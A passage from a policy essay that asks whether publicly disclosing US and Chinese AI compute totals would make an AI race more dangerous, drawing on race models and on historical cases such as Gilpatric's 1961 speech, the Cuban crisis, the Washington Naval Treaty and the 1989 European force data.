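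Compute is only one part of capability. Roussel and colleagues also count research progress and national income, and the quality of a country's engineers and data presumably matters too. In the models, public information means both states know the true gap in everything that affects performance. Even a perfectly honest count of chips would leave much of that gap uncertain.

The models also treat each country as a single developer, although companies make most decisions about testing and compete with others at home. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams always raises the risk when everyone's capability is public. With enmity at 1 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 23 to 45 per cent. Enmity between companies in the same country is probably below 1, which would reduce the risk.

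In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. They note that leading AI companies have regularly published their results while still investing significantly in safety research, which the earlier model would not predict. They think uncertainty about how AI will develop explains this. Companies may also invest in safety to please customers or regulators, so the example only weakly supports their explanation.

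### How to recognise a decisive race

Nobody can measure decisiveness (m) directly, but some observations suggest whether it is high or low. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when developers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. They also look at what officials and scientists believe. People who are confident about the remaining steps, as American and British officials had become about the atomic bomb by 1942, probably think that extra effort will reliably improve their position.

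The first two rows below follow from their account, and the last two from the formula for winning.

| What to observe | Sign of high decisiveness | Sign of low decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Developers agree on the remaining steps and meet their dates | Estimates differ widely and keep changing |
| Source of progress | Larger or better versions of known methods | New ideas that nobody can schedule |
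| Order of finish | The best-equipped developer nearly always comes first | Developers with fewer resources sometimes win |
| Cost of delay | A month of extra testing often loses the lead | Developers can wait without losing their place |

America's large advantage in computing power has produced only a modest lead in model quality. One explanation is that luck and new ideas matter so much that extra chips do not reliably bring victory, in which case decisiveness is low and disclosure would be fairly safe. Another is that China's overall capability is much closer to America's than its chip count suggests. The race would then be close, and if it was also decisive, accurate information about overall capability could be dangerous. Comparing laboratories with similar resources would help to distinguish these explanations. Luck is probably important if the laboratories often finish in a different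 order, whereas decisiveness is high if small differences in talent or computing power nearly always predict the winner.

States act on how decisive they believe a technology is, even if they are wrong. A public exchange of chip totals could encourage both governments to think that chips settle the race, making them less willing to accept delays. Decisiveness can also rise over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is safer in the early stages of a technology, and private knowledge in the final stages. A treaty that required new figures every six months would apply in both, and governments might find it hard to stop the exchange just as the race became close, since either side could take stopping as a sign that the other was about to win.

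## Cases in which a lopsided balance became public

In October 1961 the American government announced that it had far more nuclear striking power than the Soviet Union. A year later the two countries nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The announcement is one of the closest historical parallels to an American declaration of superior computing power, so it matters whether it helped cause the crisis. Two other imbalances, between navies in 1922 and between armies in 1989, became public under better conditions.

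### Sputnik and the imagined Soviet lead

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) traces the American public's fear of a "missile gap" to these two events. Both were good evidence that Soviet rockets worked, but they did not show how many missiles Moscow would build.

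Washington responded with a new space agency, federal money for science teaching and faster missile programmes. It also sent its European allies shorter-range missiles to restore their confidence in American protection. Britain received 60 Thors, Italy 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15, according to Morgan (2023) in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. Fearing it was behind, Washington had chosen missiles it could deploy quickly and close to its rival's territory, as the Soviet leader Khrushchev would later do.

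In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that American intelligence in 1957 expected the Soviet Union to have around 200 ICBMs by 1961. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four, and the United States had about 40.

Soviet deception partly caused the error. At an air show in 1955, the same bombers flew past repeatedly, and foreign officers counted them as new ones each time. The historian Timothy Naftali told the panel that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to spend more on consumers, cut his conventional forces and rely on missiles that were still years away. He boasted in the meantime because he feared the United States would exploit his weakness. He could check how well the bluff was working because a Soviet spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs had access to the intelligence estimates.

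The US Air Force, which would gain bombers and missiles from a high estimate of Soviet forces, leaked its own figures to the press. When the CIA's director refused to discuss a secret estimate with senators, one of them got him to divide 36 by 12, and the newspapers reported a Soviet lead of three to one. President Eisenhower had better evidence from U-2 spy planes, but he could not cite it without revealing the flights.

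The estimates fell in 1961. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and his superior, Robert McNamara, had concluded by February or March that the gap was in America's favour. In September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, in a document published as the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The air force's intelligence chief dissented and put the figure at about 50, arguing in part that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. Khrushchev was behaving aggressively partly to hide how small the force was, so his bluff still misled an official who had seen the secret evidence.

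### What Gilpatric revealed

Gilpatric spoke to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961. In the excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he mentions 600 heavy bombers and says that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. The excerpts give no figure for Soviet missiles, but Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman* quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe Kremlin boasts.

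Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but he now learned that Washington knew too and was willing to say so publicly. The missile balance itself had not changed, so the speech is an unusually clear example of a private fact becoming common knowledge.

Gilpatric later explained the purpose of the speech in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). The administration wanted to convince Khrushchev that it would resist any threat to Western access to Berlin. It also wanted its NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces, and Gilpatric found his talks with British, Italian and West German ministers easier afterwards. President Kennedy read the text in advance.

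According to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare, telling Khrushchev might seem threatening and make the Soviet Union hurry to catch up, and it would show Moscow how good American intelligence had become. Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration suggested a private message, because Kennedy and his brother Robert had a secret channel to Khrushchev. A private message could have called Khrushchev's bluff without embarrassing him, though it would not have reassured the allies.

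The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, replied two days later at a Communist Party congress that the threat did not frighten his country. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever tested, but Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. Khrushchev had also already dropped his end-of-year deadline for a Berlin settlement, so the speech did not cause that concession either.

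The United States continued the build-up that fear of a Soviet lead had encouraged, even after discovering that it was far ahead. Gilpatric recalled that the air force first wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles and then 2,000, and that he and McNamara recommended 1,000 after months of argument. Kennedy asked McNamara why the country needed so many when the Soviets had so few. According to Naftali, the reason was political, because nobody wanted to be blamed if Moscow started a large programme and pulled ahead four years later. Because of the American lead, officials in Washington did begin to worry less about a Soviet attack and more about Soviet-backed subversion in poorer countries, and they prepared to fight guerrillas.

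The race for the atomic bomb had gone much the same way. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein, who said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But the American project continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it for that reason.

### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

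Khrushchev proposed putting missiles in Cuba to the Soviet leadership in May 1962, seven months after Gilpatric's speech in October 1961. Morgan misdates the speech to October 1962, when the missiles were already on the island, but the CIA's catalogue entry for the *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric* (1961) confirms the earlier date.

The plan called for 36 medium-range and 24 intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had more than 500 missiles of these kinds in its western regions, where they could hit Europe but not the United States. By Morgan's estimate, moving some of them to Cuba would double or triple the number of Soviet warheads that could reach American territory. Khrushchev's advisers had told him that matching the American ICBM force would take years.

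Morgan considers the missile imbalance and the defence of Cuba the two strongest motives, but doubts that either would have been enough by itself. Fear for Cuba does not easily explain why Khrushchev sent strategic nuclear missiles. Literary Hub's *What We Still Don't Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that neither Castro nor communism can account for that choice, and attributes it to the role such weapons had played throughout the Cold War. Several of Khrushchev's aides and some Cuban officials wanted him to announce a defence pact and a package of conventional arms instead. Short-range nuclear weapons could also have threatened an invading force without threatening American cities. Khrushchev rejected both alternatives, which suggests that he wanted more than to protect the island.

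The evidence that Khrushchev feared for Cuba has nevertheless grown stronger. Thomas Blanton writes in a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project that declassified files on Operation Mongoose, the covert American campaign against Castro's government, reinforced the Soviet and Cuban claim that the threat of an American invasion had prompted the deployment. McNamara read the files and told a conference in Moscow in 1989 that, had he been a Cuban leader, he might have expected an invasion. *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023), which draws on newly released Soviet documents, emphasises the same fear, along with Khrushchev's resentment of American assertiveness in Europe.

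Part of that resentment was over the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Fifteen obsolete missiles hardly affected the military balance, but Khrushchev took them as an insult and wanted Americans to live with the same threat. The first Turkish site became operational in March 1962, two months before he proposed the Cuban deployment. The Jupiters were part of the American reaction to Sputnik, so if they were part of his reason, that reaction contributed to the crisis five years later.

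The Berlin explanation has less support. Kennedy and his advisers at first suspected that Khrushchev meant to trade the missiles for a Western withdrawal from the city. But Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis, and Morgan reports that the theory has almost disappeared from the literature because nobody has made a persuasive case for it.

Absher (2009), who worked on the CIA's Cuba estimates in 1962, stresses in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* that Khrushchev thought Kennedy weak, partly because of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and expected him to accept the missiles once they were in place. American warnings about nuclear superiority did not change Khrushchev's mind. He may have learned a good deal from the speech about American weapons but very little about Kennedy's willingness to use them.

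### The imbalance and the announcement

Khrushchev would still have had most of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba if Gilpatric had cancelled his speech. The Soviet Union would still have had few reliable ICBMs, and hundreds of American Minuteman missiles would still have been on the way. Operation Mongoose and the deployment of Jupiter missiles in Turkey would also have gone ahead.

Without the speech, he might have kept up his bluff a little longer, but it was already failing. McNamara had told reporters early in 1961 that there was no missile gap, which embarrassed the White House, and in September a leading columnist reported the lower Soviet missile numbers. The speech officially confirmed what attentive readers already knew.

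Naftali thinks this mattered a great deal. He cites Soviet records, released some forty years later, in which Khrushchev told the leadership that the Americans would now use their strength to extract concessions, as he had tried to do. Khrushchev put pressure on the United States around the world in 1962, hoping to deter it, rather than retreating until his missiles were ready. Naftali believes this led to the Cuban crisis. Morgan also lists the loss of the bluff among the reasons Khrushchev badly needed a success.

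The imbalance best explains why Khrushchev wanted missiles within range of American cities, and the threat to Castro helps explain why he chose Cuba. The speech made waiting less attractive by removing the partial protection that Khrushchev's weak force had given him while the United States overestimated it. This probably made a crisis more likely, but so much else happened in the seven months between the speech and his decision that it is hard to call the speech the main cause.

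To end the crisis, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. When the Soviet ambassador brought a letter that mentioned the missiles, Robert Kennedy handed it back, saying that its publication could ruin his career. The administration denied the deal for years. A leading country that has boasted of its superiority may find it easier to give some of it up in private.

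By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more land-based ICBMs than the United States. Kaplan told the panel that the American build-up may have spurred Moscow to match it, but that others think Moscow would have done so anyway.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921, governments largely knew what battleships the others had, because the ships took years to build and naval yearbooks listed them. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 made the ranking official by allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

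The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 ships, 30 of them American. Japan wanted its tonnage set at 70 per cent of America's. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegation and learned that Japan would accept 60 per cent if pressed, so Hughes held out for 60.

In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases, or strengthen existing ones, across much of the western Pacific. That promise would have made it hard for them to fight a war near Japan. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also saw the ratio as a restraint on the United States. The navy was already taking about a third of Japan's national budget, and he believed that Japan would fall further behind in an unlimited race.

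Many Japanese naval officers saw the ratio set by the Washington treaty as a humiliation and a danger. In 1930 a treaty signed in London extended a similar ratio to heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted it over the objections of the naval general staff, and a nationalist shot him later that year. In 1931 Herbert Yardley, who had led the American codebreakers, published an account of how they had read Japanese cables, and his book sold well in Japan. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

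The published ratio gave opponents a simple number to campaign against, but Japan had tolerated it for twelve years. During that time, the United States had barred Japanese immigrants, the Depression had discredited civilian governments and the Japanese army had seized Manchuria. The United States had also built fewer ships than the treaty allowed, but in March 1934 Congress authorised a fleet of full treaty size, which would widen the actual gap to the published ratio. Resentment of the ratio was real, but Japan's wider turn towards expansion probably mattered more.

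The treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers, so the three navies shifted some of their competition to cruisers and built more of them.

### The dispute over armies in Europe

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna in 1973 on reducing their forces in Central Europe. The talks lasted more than fifteen years and produced no treaty, partly because the two sides could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact had.

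In 1976 the Warsaw Pact declared about 805,000 ground troops in central Europe, roughly 150,000 fewer than NATO had estimated. NATO wanted each side to reduce to about 700,000. Accepting NATO's estimate would have raised the Pact's required cuts from about 105,000 troops to about 255,000. In 1985 NATO offered to drop its demand that the two sides agree on troop figures before the first reductions, in exchange for stronger inspections, but the talks remained stuck.

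The Pact finally published detailed figures for the whole of Europe on 30 January 1989, two months after NATO had published its own.

| Forces in Europe | NATO's figures, November 1988: NATO | NATO's figures: Warsaw Pact | Pact's figures, January 1989: NATO | Pact's figures: Warsaw Pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 16,424 | 51,500 | 30,690 | 59,470 |
| Combat aircraft | 3,977 | 8,250 | 7,130 | 7,876 |
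| Troops | 2.2 million | 3.1 million | 3.7 million | 3.6 million |

The Pact admitted to having more tanks than NATO had estimated, but it also counted far more NATO tanks than NATO did. Its lead was therefore about 3 to 1 by NATO's figures and 2 to 1 by its own. Troop totals differed partly because the Pact included sailors. But both sides now agreed that the Pact had many more tanks, so they could move on to arguing about what each should give up.

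New talks began in March 1989, and the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks and also capped artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters. The Pact then had about 33,000 tanks in the treaty area and NATO about 25,000, so the equal ceilings required the Pact to remove more than twice as many as NATO.

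Political change began before the figures were published. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, needed to cut military spending and had already accepted intrusive inspections in the missile treaty of 1987. In December 1988, a month before the figures appeared, he announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe without waiting for an agreement. By the time the alliances signed the treaty on conventional forces, Germany had reunified and the Warsaw Pact was falling apart. Publication gave the negotiators a starting point and made Gorbachev's promises easier to check, but it did not create the willingness to disarm.

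Even then, the declared figures caused trouble. Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area it covered. Moscow also claimed that three army divisions were exempt because it had transferred them to the navy. The two sides settled that dispute only in June 1991.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who made the balance public | Was disclosure mutual? | Limits or assurances | Quick remedy for the side that was, or felt, weaker |
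|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | The Soviet Union, which appeared to be ahead | No | None | American missiles in Europe |
| Gilpatric's speech, 1961 | The United States, which was ahead | No | None | Soviet missiles in Cuba |
| Washington treaty, 1922 | All the parties, in a treaty | Yes | Ceilings on ships and limits on bases | None in battleships, some in cruisers |
| European forces, 1989 | Both alliances, after the Pact's long resistance | Yes | Soviet cuts already announced, treaty ceilings later | NATO didn't need one |

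The two calmer cases combined mutual disclosure with limits, which is encouraging for a compute declaration attached to a wider agreement. But governments that want to get along are also more likely to disclose, accept limits and avoid a crisis. Gorbachev's change of policy, for example, could explain all three. The Washington treaty is somewhat better evidence for limits themselves, because Japan accepted an inferior position while many of its officers remained suspicious of the United States. Katō could present the promise about Pacific bases to those officers as a concession to Japan.

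Among these cases, only NATO, in 1988, volunteered figures that showed its own weakness, and it could use them to argue that the Warsaw Pact should make the larger cuts. Khrushchev hid Soviet weakness for years, and Japan's tonnage was already known. Most of the uncertainty about computing power concerns China's stock, so a declaration from China, the trailing state, would be the most useful. NATO's example says little about how such a declaration would turn out, because a low Chinese total would suggest that American export controls were working.

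China also lacks a remedy as quick as the one Khrushchev tried. He already had hundreds of missiles and only needed to move some of them closer to the United States. Beijing's nearest equivalent might be to release the 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong. On the central estimate for the end of 2025, that would reduce the American lead from 7.6:1 to about 5.8:1. To offset the gap faster, Beijing would have to look outside computing, as Khrushchev looked outside his ICBM programme.

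Like a one-sided American declaration about computing power, Gilpatric's speech announced the leader's superiority and offered nothing in return. Such a declaration would probably have a milder effect on China than the speech had on the Soviet Union. Khrushchev had built his diplomacy on a claim to be ahead in missiles, whereas executives at DeepSeek and Alibaba openly complain that they are short of computing power, so a declaration would expose less of a bluff. Chips also threaten China less directly than missiles threatened the Soviet Union, so Beijing's reaction would depend more on what it thought Washington meant to do with them.

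Sputnik is a better parallel for an unexpectedly good AI model than for a disclosed gap in computing power. Many Americans made the comparison when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Like the satellite, R1 proved that a rival could do something difficult and left outsiders guessing about the resources behind it. A count of chips would supply the kind of information that was missing in 1957, though it would not show what Chinese engineers could do with the chips.

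The naval ratio would be hard to copy. Hughes could offer to scrap American battleships because the American government owned them, but Google and Amazon own their chips, so Washington would have to compel or compensate them. Battleships also lasted, and the treaty generally allowed a navy to replace one only after twenty years. Sales of AI compute double about every nine months, so a ratio agreed in January would cover only about half of the world's compute by October. Negotiators could instead set a ratio for each year's purchases, but they would be arguing about chips not yet made.

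The European dispute most closely resembles the chip case as an accounting problem. Soviet commanders had to send their tanks east by rail, where Western intelligence could watch them. But a Chinese company could use computing power outside the territory covered by a declaration by renting chips in Malaysia, and Beijing might not know about it.
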